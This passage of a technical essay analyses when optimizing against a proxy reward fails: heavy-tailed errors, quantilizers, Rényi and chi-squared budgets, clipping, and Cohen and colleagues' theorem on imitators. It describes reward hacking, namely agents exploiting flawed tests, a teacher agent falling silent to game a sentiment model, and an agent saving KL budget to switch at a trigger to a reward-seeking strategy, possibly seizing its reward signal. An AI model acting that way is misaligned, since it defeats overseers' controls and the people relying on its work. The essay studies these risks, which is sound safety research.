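- V has a lighter tail than X by more than a factor of t. Formally, for some p > 1, tᵖ times the chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that X exceeds t, goes to zero.

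The average of V given U ≥ t then goes to the average of V under π₀.

The second assumption is slightly stronger than a heavy tail, but power laws, lognormals and tails like e^(−√x) all satisfy it. Under this assumption, a sum of two errors is large almost only when one of them is large by itself, and either error can be the large one. For example, if the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², a given error exceeds 100 once in 10,000 draws, while two given errors both exceed 50 only once in 6.25 million.

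The sum V + X behaves in much the same way, so a very high score almost always comes from a very large X. An output with true utility v needs an error of at least t − v to pass, so its chance of passing, relative to that of an output with zero true utility, is

Q(v) = P(X ≥ t − v) / P(X ≥ t).

Selection multiplies the base probability of each v by Q(v) and then rescales. If Q were 1 everywhere, V would keep its base distribution. Under the power law with t = 100, Q(3) is 1.06 and Q(−3) is 0.94, so an output with V = 3 is only 13 percent more likely to pass than one with V = −3. If the error is instead normal with variance 3, and V is standard normal, a threshold of 7.4 selects the same fraction of outputs, one in 10,000. In that case, an output with V = 3 is about six million times more likely to pass than one with V = −3.

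The proof has to show that the rest of V's range doesn't spoil this. It uses a function h(t) that grows to infinity, but slowly enough for the error's tail to stay almost flat over a distance of h(t), and it divides the possible values of V into four regions:

- Below −h(t), outputs are rare under π₀, and selection makes them rarer still.
- Between −h(t) and h(t), Q is close to 1. Nearly all selected outputs are here, in almost the same proportions as under π₀.
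- Between h(t) and t − h(t), an output needs both a fairly large V and a fairly large X. This is much less likely than one very large X, because X is subexponential and V has a lighter tail.
- Above t − h(t), V is almost large enough to pass without help from the error. Such outputs have enormous true utility, but V's tail is light enough to make their contribution to the average negligible.

The third assumption requires the tails to differ by more than a factor of t because of the last region. Suppose the error follows the 1/x² power law and the chance that V exceeds v is 1/v³ for v ≥ 1, so the two tails differ by exactly a factor of t. Only about one in t selected outputs then has V above t, but those outputs average 1.5t, so they add 1.5 to the overall average. As t grows, average true utility approaches 3 instead of its base value of 1.5. If V's tail is 1/v^2.5, average true utility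 goes to infinity, even though the error still has the heavier tail.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that introduced this model before the paper, points out that the theorem also holds with V and X swapped. If V has the heavier tail by a sufficient margin, the average error returns to its base value and all the gain from selection is in V. If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, a selected output's score usually comes almost entirely from one of them, with each equally likely. By symmetry, the average V is then at least t/2.

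When true utility V and error X are both normally distributed, a high score most likely comes partly from V and partly from X. This is the light-tailed case of Theorem 6, where average true utility rises without limit as the selection threshold rises. An exponential error with mean 1 falls between the conditions of the two theorems. Selection then weights the density of V by e^v, so the average of a standard normal V levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

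### Moderate selection works best

Theorem 5 describes only the limit. Before reaching it, true utility rises and then falls. In the table, V is standard normal and independent of the error, and the entries are averages of V among the selected outputs:

| Fraction kept, q | Error with tail 1/x² | Normal error with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
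| 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the best quantilizer keeps about a fifth of the base policy's outputs. A quantilizer that keeps only the top 0.01% (q = 0.0001) has an average error of about 200 and loses almost all of the gain in V. When the threshold t is high, the average of V is roughly 2/t. Keeping a fraction 100 times smaller raises t tenfold, which removes about nine tenths of the remaining gain.

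The heavy-tailed proxy is the better of the two when selection is mild. Three quarters of its errors lie between 1 and 2, so it ranks ordinary outputs quite accurately. Developers who compared the two proxies by keeping the highest-scoring half of a sample would choose the heavy-tailed one, even though it fails under strong selection.

Outputs with moderate scores also have a higher average V than those with the highest scores. The average is about 1.0 for scores close to 4, 0.3 for a score of 10, and 0.03 for a score of 100. A policy that sampled only outputs with scores between 3 and 5 would have an average V of 0.98, more than any quantilizer achieves with this proxy. But choosing that range requires knowing how the errors are distributed or measuring true utility at several score levels.

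Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each n. They drew true utility, V, from either a normal distribution or a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with exponent 10. When the error had a standard deviation, they scaled V to have twice that standard deviation, so that most of the ordinary variation in the proxy came from true utility. With normal errors, V rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student t errors, V rose and then began to decline at around n = 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. In the sixth, which paired the lightest-tailed Student t error with the Student t V, they report that V peaked near n = 100,000 and then declined, but that peak is beyond the largest n they say they tested.

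In another experiment, the errors came from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean. True utility then never rose significantly above its base value. So an intermediate optimum isn't always worth looking for, even if V and X are independent.

Averaging many independent evaluations of each output makes large errors rarer but leaves the tail heavy, because the central limit theorem makes averages look normal only near the centre of the distribution. For subexponential errors, the sum of k errors exceeds a large x about k times as often as one error does. With 100 evaluations and the 1/x² tail, the average error therefore exceeds its mean by t with probability of about 1/(100t²), which is still a power law. At q = 0.0001, averaging raises the gain in V from 0.02 to about 0.2. Taking the median of only three evaluations raises it to about 0.3, because the median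 is badly wrong only when at least two of the three evaluations are. Both remedies depend on independent errors, and people rating the same persuasive text will probably make similar mistakes.

### The benefit disappears but the cost bound remains

When V and X are independent, selection can't make average true utility lower than it is under π₀, however heavy their tails are. Q(v) never decreases as v increases, so selection can only shift V upward or leave its distribution unchanged. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise. The word "catastrophic" therefore overstates what Theorem 5 proves about a quantilizer, which wastes the effort of selection without lowering average true utility.

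Another exercise in the post considers unbiased evaluators whose errors depend on the true utility V. In the earlier examples of this kind, average true utility levelled off as the threshold rose, but it can also fall without limit. Suppose V is standard normal and the proxy equals V whenever V is positive. When V is negative, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation V², so the worst outputs are the hardest to judge. About one output in 2,100 scores above 10. The average true utility of those outputs is −2.8, and the average keeps falling as the threshold rises.

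Errors of this kind seem likely in the post's intended application, which is sampling many possible plans for making AI safe and keeping those that people rate highly. According to the post, dependence is likely because elaborate plans probably have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. A commenter raised the stronger objection that an expert's rating may track quality well for ordinary proposals but lose all connection with it for proposals that contain skilled psychological manipulation, and that kind of error doesn't resemble independent noise. This seems right, so Theorem 5 is better understood as showing that heavy tails alone can make selection fail than as predicting what strong selection would do.

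The quantilizer's cost bound also holds in the dependent cases, but a KL budget provides no such bound. In the earlier example where V = −X/2 and X has the 1/x² tail, a policy only 0.0017 nats from π₀ lowered the average V from −1 to about −101. A quantilizer at the same divergence has q = 0.998 and can't lower the average below −1.002. Even at q = 0.01, the average can't fall below −100, and its actual value is −10.

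When errors are heavy-tailed, a quantilizer thus still limits expected harm but no longer provides a benefit, whereas a KL budget alone may provide neither a benefit nor such a limit. Designers who can't rule out heavy tails therefore have a strong reason to prefer a cap on probability ratios, provided the base policy's own expected harm is acceptably low.

### How fast best-of-n reward grows

Best-of-n has the same kind of protection, since it can make no output more than n times as likely, but its proxy reward can still grow very quickly with n. The best of n draws is typically near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. That level is (ln n)^(1/θ) if the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t^θ), a Weibull tail with exponent θ, and n^(1/a) if the chance is 1/tᵃ.

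Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected maximum grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ) when the tail is at most as heavy as a Weibull tail with θ below 1, and that independent Weibull variables reach this rate. Power laws are heavier than any Weibull tail, so their bound doesn't cover them. The table gives the expected proxy reward of best-of-n for four distributions of the reward under π₀:

| Chance that the reward exceeds t | Growth with n | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
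|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | √(2 ln n) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| e^(−t), exponential | ln n | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14 |
| e^(−√t), Weibull with θ = 1/2 | (ln n)² | 29 | 97 | 209 |
| 1/t², power law with a = 2 | √n | 18 | 177 | 1,772 |

At n = 100, the Weibull reward is higher than the power-law reward, although its tail is lighter. A modest sample may therefore be too small to show which kind of heavy tail a reward has. Plotting the reward over a wide range of n is more informative. Under a power law, every hundredfold increase in n multiplies the reward by about the same factor, here 10, while under a Weibull tail the factor shrinks towards 1 as n grows.

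Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n, unlike training with a KL penalty, avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under Weibull-type rewards. This is true only in that the proxy reward can't grow without limit at a fixed n. Their bound doesn't cover true utility, V, which catastrophic Goodhart also concerns. If the error has the e^(−√t) tail and V is standard normal and independent of the error, best-of-10,000 raises the proxy by about 95 and V by about 0.06. With the power-law error, V peaks at about 0.75 when n is around 8, then falls to about 0.3 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 10,000.

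Designers who know something about the tail of V can still tell from the proxy's growth how much of the gain must be error. Choosing the best of 10,000 outputs by true utility would raise a standard normal V by only 3.9. If the proxy reaches 177, nearly all of that must be error, whether or not V and X are independent. Without knowing about V's tail, designers can't tell whether the growth comes from error or utility, because a proxy whose heavy tail came entirely from V would produce the same curve. In that case, selecting as hard as possible would be the right choice.

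## Stronger divergences and bounded rewards

Developers can restrict probability ratios more than a KL budget does without capping every one of them. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas the Rényi divergences, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, average a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm. For any order α above 1,

D_α = ln( E_π[ (π/π₀)^(α−1) ] ) / (α − 1).

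As α approaches 1, D_α approaches the KL divergence D. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio, and as α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. For any two policies, D_α never falls as α rises, so a budget of a given size is at least as strict at a higher order.

Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1:

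χ² = E_π₀[ (π/π₀ − 1)² ], and D₂ = ln(1 + χ²).

The worst policy within 0.1 nats of KL made a one-in-a-million outcome about 12,000 times as likely. Its order-2 divergence is 5.0 nats, because the few outputs with huge ratios dominate the average. But best-of-n sampling has similar divergences at every order. Best-of-100 is at most 3.6 nats from the base policy in KL, 3.9 at order 2 and 4.6 at infinite order, by a formula Mroueh derives. A quantilizer gives every output in its top fraction q the same ratio, so all its divergences equal ln(1/q).

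### Rare outcomes under a Rényi budget

Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, turns a Rényi budget into a limit on bad outcomes. For non-negative f and g, it gives

E[fg] ≤ ( E[f^α] )^(1/α) × ( E[g^(α/(α−1))] )^((α−1)/α).

Take averages under π₀, let f be the probability ratio, and let g be 1 for bad outputs and 0 for all others. The left side is then π(bad). On the right, E_π₀[(π/π₀)^α] equals e^((α−1)D_α) by the definition of D_α, and the average involving g is p, the base probability of a bad output. So

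π(bad) ≤ ( p e^(D_α) )^((α−1)/α).

With p = 10⁻⁶ and a budget of 4.6 nats, p e^(D_α) is 10⁻⁴, and the limit depends only on the exponent:

| Order of the divergence | Largest probability of the bad outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL, exact ceiling) | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.001 |
| Infinite (the quantilizer's cap) | 0.0001 |

The stricter limits reduce the proxy reward only slightly when it is normally distributed. At 4.6 nats, the best policy gains 3.03 standard deviations under a KL budget, 2.75 under an order-2 budget and 2.67 under a cap on every ratio. Moving from KL to order 2 therefore reduces the largest possible gain by 9 percent and the worst-case probability by a factor of 38. A safer base policy also helps more under an order-2 budget than under a KL budget. Reducing p to 10⁻¹² lowers the worst-case probability a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁵, under order 2, but only to 0.18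 under KL.

Hölder's limit is loose for small budgets. At a budget of zero, order 2 still gives a limit of 0.001 for a one-in-a-million outcome. Applying the inequality to the ratio minus 1 gives the exact ceiling for chi-squared:

π(bad) ≤ p + √( χ² p(1 − p) ).

This bound approaches p as the budget goes to zero. With a budget of 0.1 nats, it is 0.0003 for Rényi divergence of order 2 and 0.012 for KL.

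Designers who can accept only a very small risk still have to choose a tiny order-2 budget. To keep the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome below 10⁻⁴, they need D₂ of at most 0.01 nats, which allows a normally distributed proxy reward to rise by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The quantilizer meets the same limit while gaining 2.67 standard deviations. A higher order doesn't make dangerous policies easier to detect either, because D₂ estimated from a batch that happens to contain no bad replies would also be near zero.

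### Which costs have a bound

For a cost c that is never negative, the same argument gives

E_π[c] ≤ e^((α−1)D_α/α) × ( E_π₀[ c^(α/(α−1)) ] )^((α−1)/α).

The bound is useful only if c has a finite moment of order α/(α−1) under π₀. This is the third moment for α = 1.5, the second for α = 2, and the mean as α goes to infinity. If the chance that c exceeds x is 1/x³, moments of order below 3 are finite, so α must be greater than 1.5. If the chance is 1/x², α must be greater than 2. Chi-squared corresponds to α = 2, so it gives no useful bound in this second case, and a policy with any positive chi-squared budget can reach an unlimited average cost by spreading the budget over many sizes of extreme error.

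Designers therefore have to know roughly how heavy the tail is before they can choose an order, and they have seen the least of the part that matters. Capping every ratio avoids this problem because it limits every loss with a finite mean.

When the moment is finite, the improvement over KL is large. Suppose harm occurs once in a million base outputs, and its size follows the 1/x³ power law. A KL budget sets no limit on expected harm, but an order-2 budget of 4.6 nats limits it to 0.017, and a quantilizer at the same divergence limits it to 0.00015.

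For order 2 there is also a two-sided version, which holds for any quantity f with a finite variance under π₀:

|E_π[f] − E_π₀[f]| ≤ √( χ² × variance of f ).

If f is true utility, the inequality limits how far V can fall or rise, and both limits shrink to zero as π approaches π₀. If f is the proxy reward, with standard deviation σ, then E_π[U] − βχ² can exceed the base policy's average reward by at most σ²/(4β). So a chi-squared penalty bounds the objective for many heavy-tailed rewards that leave it unbounded under a KL penalty.

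### The best policy under a Rényi budget

Zhang and colleagues work out which policy earns the most proxy reward within a Rényi budget. Let z be an output's probability ratio, λ the price of the constraint, and t the price of giving probability to one output instead of another. Each output then contributes (U − t)z − λz^α to the objective. This is largest at z = 0 if U is at most t, and otherwise where its derivative is zero, so the ratio is proportional to

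(U − t)^(1/(α−1)) for U above t, and zero for all other outputs.

The budget determines t. If the budget is large enough for the policy to produce only top-scoring outputs, sampling them in their base proportions is optimal.

At order 2, an output's weight relative to its base probability is proportional to how far its score exceeds t. An output 1,000 points above t therefore gets 1,000 times the weight of one that is 1 point above, whereas exponential tilting with β = 1 would give it e⁹⁹⁹ times the weight. As α goes to infinity, the exponent on this excess goes to zero, every output above t gets equal weight, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. Extreme rewards have less influence because the weights grow as a power of the excess rather than exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at t, but truncation removes low-scoring outputs.

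For a reward with the 1/x³ tail, the best policy within a budget of 4.6 nats of order-2 Rényi divergence drops every output that scores below 2.9 and raises the average reward from 1.5 to 8.8. A quantilizer with the same budget reaches 7.0. Neither average measures true utility. If the error X has this tail and true utility is V = −X/2, the proxy reward X + V equals X/2, and the order-2 policy raises it by 3.6 while lowering true utility by 3.6.

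Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for rewards whose tails are at most as heavy as a Weibull tail with exponent θ. If C measures the scale of the reward's deviations from its base average, then

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ C ( 2^(1/θ) (D_α + K)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where K depends only on α and θ. For large budgets the limit grows like D_α raised to the power 1/θ. The Hölder bound grows exponentially with the budget, so this is a real improvement when the budget is large.

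The paper's constants make the theorem's bound very loose at ordinary budgets. For a reward that exceeds t with probability e^(−√t), θ = 1/2 and C is about 5. The order-2 bound is then about 1,700 at a budget of zero, where π and π₀ are the same policy and the gain is zero. At 4.6 nats it is about 3,800, while the chi-squared inequality gives 44. The theorem's bound is lower than the chi-squared bound only above about 16 nats. Like the paper's bound for best-of-n, it doesn't cover power laws, although Hölder's inequality does when the order is high enough.

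Zhang and colleagues say the theorem shows that a Rényi constraint prevents catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model". That qualification matters because this theorem also omits true utility.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Reward models have errors partly because developers train them on limited data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a chi-squared penalty controls this source of error better than a KL penalty. They modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of replies that people have ranked, without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the tilting formula to get U = β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant, so the policy's own probability ratios can serve as its reward. Huang and colleagues replace ln z, where z = π/π₀, with z + ln z. This one-line change corresponds to a penalty of β(KL + χ²/2).

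This penalty can limit the ratios much more tightly than a KL penalty with the same β. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. The optimal policy's values of z + ln z then differ by at most R/β between any two outputs. Ratios average 1 under π₀, so the smallest is at most 1, and its value of z + ln z is also at most 1. The largest value is therefore at most 1 + R/β, so no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, ratios can be as large as e^(R/β). When R/β is 10, the limit is 11 under this penalty and about 22,000 under the KL penalty. A fairer comparison would let developers choose a different β for each penalty, and a KL penalty with R/β = 2.4 also limits the ratios to about 11.

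The main argument for chi-squared concerns what a reward model's accuracy on the base policy implies about its accuracy elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality at order 2,

E_π[ |X| ] ≤ √( (1 + χ²) × E_π₀[X²] ).

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on outputs from the base policy π₀, the average absolute error is at most 1 for any policy whose order-2 Rényi divergence from π₀ is at most 4.6 nats. A KL budget does not guarantee this, because an error that is small on average under π₀ can still have a heavy tail. Huang and colleagues apply the inequality to the difference in reward between two replies, since only differences can be inferred from rankings.

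The factor 1 + χ² is their coverage coefficient, which measures how well samples from π₀ represent another policy. It is 1 for π₀ itself and a million for a policy that always gives an output that π₀ gives once in a million draws. Their theorem shows that, with n ranked pairs and a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst coverage of any policy that training could produce. The new guarantee therefore protects against a model that drifts into regions with little data. Because the coefficient is 1 for π₀, it also implies that the trained policy can't be much worse than π₀ when n is large.

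Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible outputs. In a version with n = 1,000, the base policy produces a safe output, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare outputs, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1 in 2,000. A common output worth 0 has the remaining probability. There is a 14 percent chance that a thousand pairs include neither rare output, so the data can't be used to tell which one is good. If the learned reward then swaps their values, at β = 0.05 the KL-penalized policy produces the worthless rare output 96 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the policy with the mixed penalty.

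At β = 0.145, the KL-penalized policy in this example gives the safe output 94 percent of the time and falls only 0.03 short of always giving it, so the paper's claim that no choice of β makes DPO comparable is too strong. The mixed penalty's shortfall at its own best β is 0.003, about ten times smaller, but 0.03 is already about 1/√n, the rate that the theorem guarantees for the new method. Huang and colleagues rely on a more elaborate construction for their general claim.

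Choosing the best β for the theorem also requires knowing the comparator's coverage, which developers don't know. Without it, the guarantee depends on the square of the coverage, so a comparator with a coverage of 100 needs 100 times as much data as it would if the coverage were known. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a method, PEPO, whose bound doesn't require knowing the coverage in advance. The constant in Huang and colleagues' guarantee also grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. With a range of 5, it includes a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, which they attribute to the standard model of how people choose between two replies.

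The theorem has a more basic limit, because its "true reward" is whatever explains people's choices. If labelers consistently prefer summaries that copy the source, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected, more data will only teach the policy to copy more reliably. The theorem covers errors from too little data, but not a difference between what people choose and what the designers want.

### Clipping the reward

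Developers can also leave the KL penalty alone and change the reward. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two policies is at most √(D/2). A reward that always lies between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than that distance, so

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ √(D/2).

At 0.1 nats, the limit is 0.22. Above 2 nats it exceeds 1, the most a reward on this scale can gain, so it is uninformative. Mroueh considers the assumption of bounded rewards unrealistic for most reward models, because their last step is a linear layer with no built-in maximum. But developers can impose a maximum by clipping, which replaces every score above some level b with b.

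Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, though the bound has to apply to each output's score and not only to the average. For example, the policy that made errors above a million occur once in 10,000 outputs had a gain of 200. Clipping each score at 50 reduces that gain to less than 0.005.

Setting the clipping level b from the base policy's scores gives a stronger result. Suppose a fraction m of base outputs score at least b. The tilting factor e^(U/β) is at most e^(b/β), and its average Z is at least m e^(b/β), so no probability ratio in the tilted policy exceeds 1/m. If developers clip at the level that 1 percent of base outputs reach, the tilted policy has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, no matter how small β is or how heavy the original tail was. As β goes to zero, the tilted policy approaches that quantilizer.

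They can estimate this level from a few thousand samples, which is much easier than measuring the extreme tail. They need a separate level for each prompt, though, and the result applies to the optimal policy. Training might instead produce a policy that concentrates on a few of the outputs tied at the top, where the clipped reward no longer distinguishes good from bad. Such a policy can be optimal under a fixed KL budget of more than ln(1/m).

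The clip level also affects true utility. The tilted policy approaches a quantilizer as β goes to zero, so a clip that very few base outputs reach loses as much of the gain in V as a quantilizer with a very small q.

Clipping rewards distorts the goal when the true outcomes are heavy-tailed. Consider a trading system whose strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the remaining day. Its average profit is −9.01 a day. If daily profits are clipped to between −1 and 1, the average becomes 0.98, and training would favor this strategy over one that earns 0.5 every day. Clipping only the gains avoids this mistake because the loss of 1,000 counts in full. The cap on probability ratios still holds, since it depends only on the upper limit. But a strategy that loses 1 on 99 days and earns 1,000 on the other would appear to lose 0.98 a day, although it earns an average of 9.01.

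This loss of information is probably minor for a chatbot, since few replies are a thousand times better than a good one. But in investment or scientific research, a few successes may account for most of the value, so clipping would remove much of what the designers want to reward. They would have to decide whether the largest scores are more likely to be real successes or errors.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

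Some training uses rewards that are already bounded, such as a reward of 1 when a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. No error in such a reward can be larger than 1. The cap from clipping also applies, with m equal to the base policy's pass rate. If π₀ passes 1 percent of the time, the tilted policy makes no output more than 100 times as likely as π₀ does.

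This cap is weakest on the hardest problems, where m is smallest. Suppose the base policy solves a programming problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests once in 100,000. The tilted policy keeps the base proportions among passing outputs, so about 1 percent of its passes are exploits. On a harder problem, where honest solutions occur once in 10 million attempts and the exploit is as common as before, 99 percent of its passes are exploits. A KL budget of 10 nats lets the tilted policy pass the harder problem 90 percent of the time.

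The error in this example never exceeds 1, so it has no heavy tail. Optimization still fails because exploits are more common than honest solutions among the outputs that pass, and neither a KL nor a Rényi penalty favors an honest solution over an exploit with the same score and base probability. Better tests or a base policy that exploits flaws less often would help.

Bounding the reward for each task also doesn't bound the total over many tasks. An agent that earns 1 point for every test passed, and can create new tests for itself, has no maximum score. Developers who want the protection of a bounded reward would have to limit the total for the whole episode.

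## When the base policy does not make the bad outcome rare

Every bound so far starts from the probability p of a bad outcome under the base policy π₀, which is usually a model that has learned to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations p can differ greatly from the probability that a person would cause the outcome, and that an optimizer will exploit the difference. So p may not be small even if developers have good reason to think that careful people would almost never cause the outcome. This argument doesn't need heavy-tailed errors, because the utility Cohen and colleagues consider always lies between 0 and 1.

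### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Let τ be the trusted policy, the behaviour of the people the model imitates. Training the imitator π₀ on examples of their behaviour makes KL(τ‖π₀) small, but this direction of KL hardly penalizes π₀ for giving a little probability to things people never do. If the imitator takes such an action once in 1,000 times, KL(τ‖π₀) is only 0.001 nats. A policy that takes the action every time has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from π₀ but an infinite divergence from τ.

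KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, an optimized policy π and the human policy τ can both be within ε of the imitator π₀ while KL(π‖τ) is infinite. In their example, τ never takes a certain action, and π₀ and π both take it with probability ε/2. With ε = 0.01, τ is 0.005 nats from π₀, and π is identical to π₀. So a policy that has used none of its KL budget can do something the people it imitates never would.

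The infinite divergence overstates the problem here, since π takes the action only one time in 200. The example proves that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people, but the possible harm depends on how much probability the imitator assigns to bad behaviour.

### Why a Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

A Bayesian imitator has many hypotheses about how people choose their actions. It gives more weight to those that predicted past actions well, and predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized version called Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are computer programs and a program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight.

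Their Theorem 1 concerns an event E that has never happened before, either in the training data or since. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with expected utility above some target and follows it.
2. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the second program's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.
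3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. This is true for every program in the collection. When E happens, the altered programs together therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. All the altered programs now predict the same reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it.

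The probability ratio between the reward-seeking policy and the imitator is thus at most 2^Δ, so their KL divergence is at most Δ ln 2 nats, or 27.7 nats if Δ is 40 bits. The formula printed in the theorem divides by log 2, but the proof requires multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives 57.7 nats, which is still a true bound but about twice as loose as it should be. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1, so the formula correctly gives 40 bits.

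The proof doesn't depend on how the people behaved before E. Even if they were extremely careful and the training data contained a trillion examples of their care, the altered programs would predict all those examples equally well.

A weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ is about one in a trillion, which would be negligible if developers only sampled from the imitator. With a KL budget of 10 nats, however, a policy could follow the reward-seeking strategy 38 percent of the time, by the bound for rare outcomes. A quantilizer at the same divergence could follow it at most once in 50 million times if the imitator's probability is exactly 2⁻⁴⁰. But the proof limits the probability ratio itself, so a cap of 2⁴⁰ on every ratio would also allow the strategy every time, as would a Rényi budget of 27.7 nats of any order.

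### How long the description is

Forty bits is five characters of ordinary text, so a realistic Δ is probably much larger. Δ covers the utility function, the event E, the target, and a constant for the search procedure. A utility function that adds up rewards is short. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small because it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. They don't estimate it, though, and it depends on the programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the strategy would use 693 nats of KL, far more than the budgets in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

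The target is the least intuitive part, because the program needs the product of the target utility and the probability the imitator gave to the entire history so far. That probability may be tiny, but the program needs only a rough value. For a history with probability 2^(−1,000,000,000), specifying the product to within 1 percent takes around 50 bits, most of them for the exponent. The length of this part therefore grows only with the logarithm of the history's improbability, measured in bits.

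A long-lived agent might be able to save up 693 nats of KL budget. If developers allow 0.01 nats per action and let the agent keep what it doesn't use, it has enough after about 69,000 actions. Copying π₀ uses none of the budget, so the agent can do that until a suitable event occurs, then use everything it has saved at once.

More training data rules out some triggers, because an event in the data is no longer unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that more data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the agent has reached step T", which are easy to describe when T is a round number, however large. The result doesn't limit how long the agent must wait for such an event, so the simplest trigger might come after the system has been retired.

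The theorem also doesn't prove that the reward-seeking policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume that the only way to get nearly maximal reward permanently is to do something unsafe, such as take control of the reward signal, and that the agent is clever enough to find it. In another setting, the same policy might be harmless.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The earlier Mixtral experiment, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to fall silent, tested part of this argument. Silence increased the agent's reward because the sentiment model, DistilBERT, scored each student reply separately, and empty turns use so few tokens that many more of them fit into a conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

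Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore switched to a KL budget for the whole conversation, which they raised gradually from zero over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had earned much less reward than the others.

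GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy named first:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3 | 85.7 |

So training made the teacher worse and simpler, and a larger budget made the effect stronger.

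Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent moved further from real people than from Mixtral. This may well be true, but their experiment doesn't establish it. With 10 nats, a policy can do in every conversation what the base model does in one of 22,000, and they find it implausible that teachers fall silent in response to a friendly student even that often. The 10-nat agent didn't fall silent reliably, though. If it did so in only half its conversations, 10 nats would be enough even if Mixtral did so in just one of 1.9 billion. Mixtral's training text presumably also includes blank forms and broken transcripts, where empty turns are normal.

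The low sampling temperature also made it easier for the student to stay silent. The experimenters generated its replies at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model nearly always picks the most likely next token. Once an empty reply became the most likely one, the student gave it almost every time.

Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that Mixtral and their training method were too weak to produce the failure described in the theorem. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing reward, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. It does support their claim that an optimizer can switch an imitator into a simple pattern with a one-time increase in KL divergence, then continue the pattern with little further increase.

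### From ideal imitators to trained networks

Whether the theorem applies to real language models depends largely on this one-time KL increase. Suppose a strategy takes 100 unusual actions. If the base model gives each one a probability of 1/10, the strategy's KL divergence from the base model is 230 nats. If the model can predict the pattern after five actions and gives each later one a probability of 0.99, the divergence is only 12.5 nats. A Solomonoff imitator can learn to predict any pattern that a program can produce, including the results of a long search for the best plan. A trained network does a limited amount of computation for each token and can't run such a search, so it would probably give each step of a clever plan a low probability.

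There are also reasons to expect some similarity between language models and Bayesian imitators. Language models are trained to minimize KL(τ‖π₀), the same divergence that a Bayesian would want to make small. Cohen and colleagues also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Mixtral did recognize the pattern of silence, and a more capable base model should recognize more complicated patterns, which would reduce the KL divergence needed to exploit them. The theorem therefore seems a poor estimate of the risk from Mixtral but a reasonable warning about much stronger imitators.

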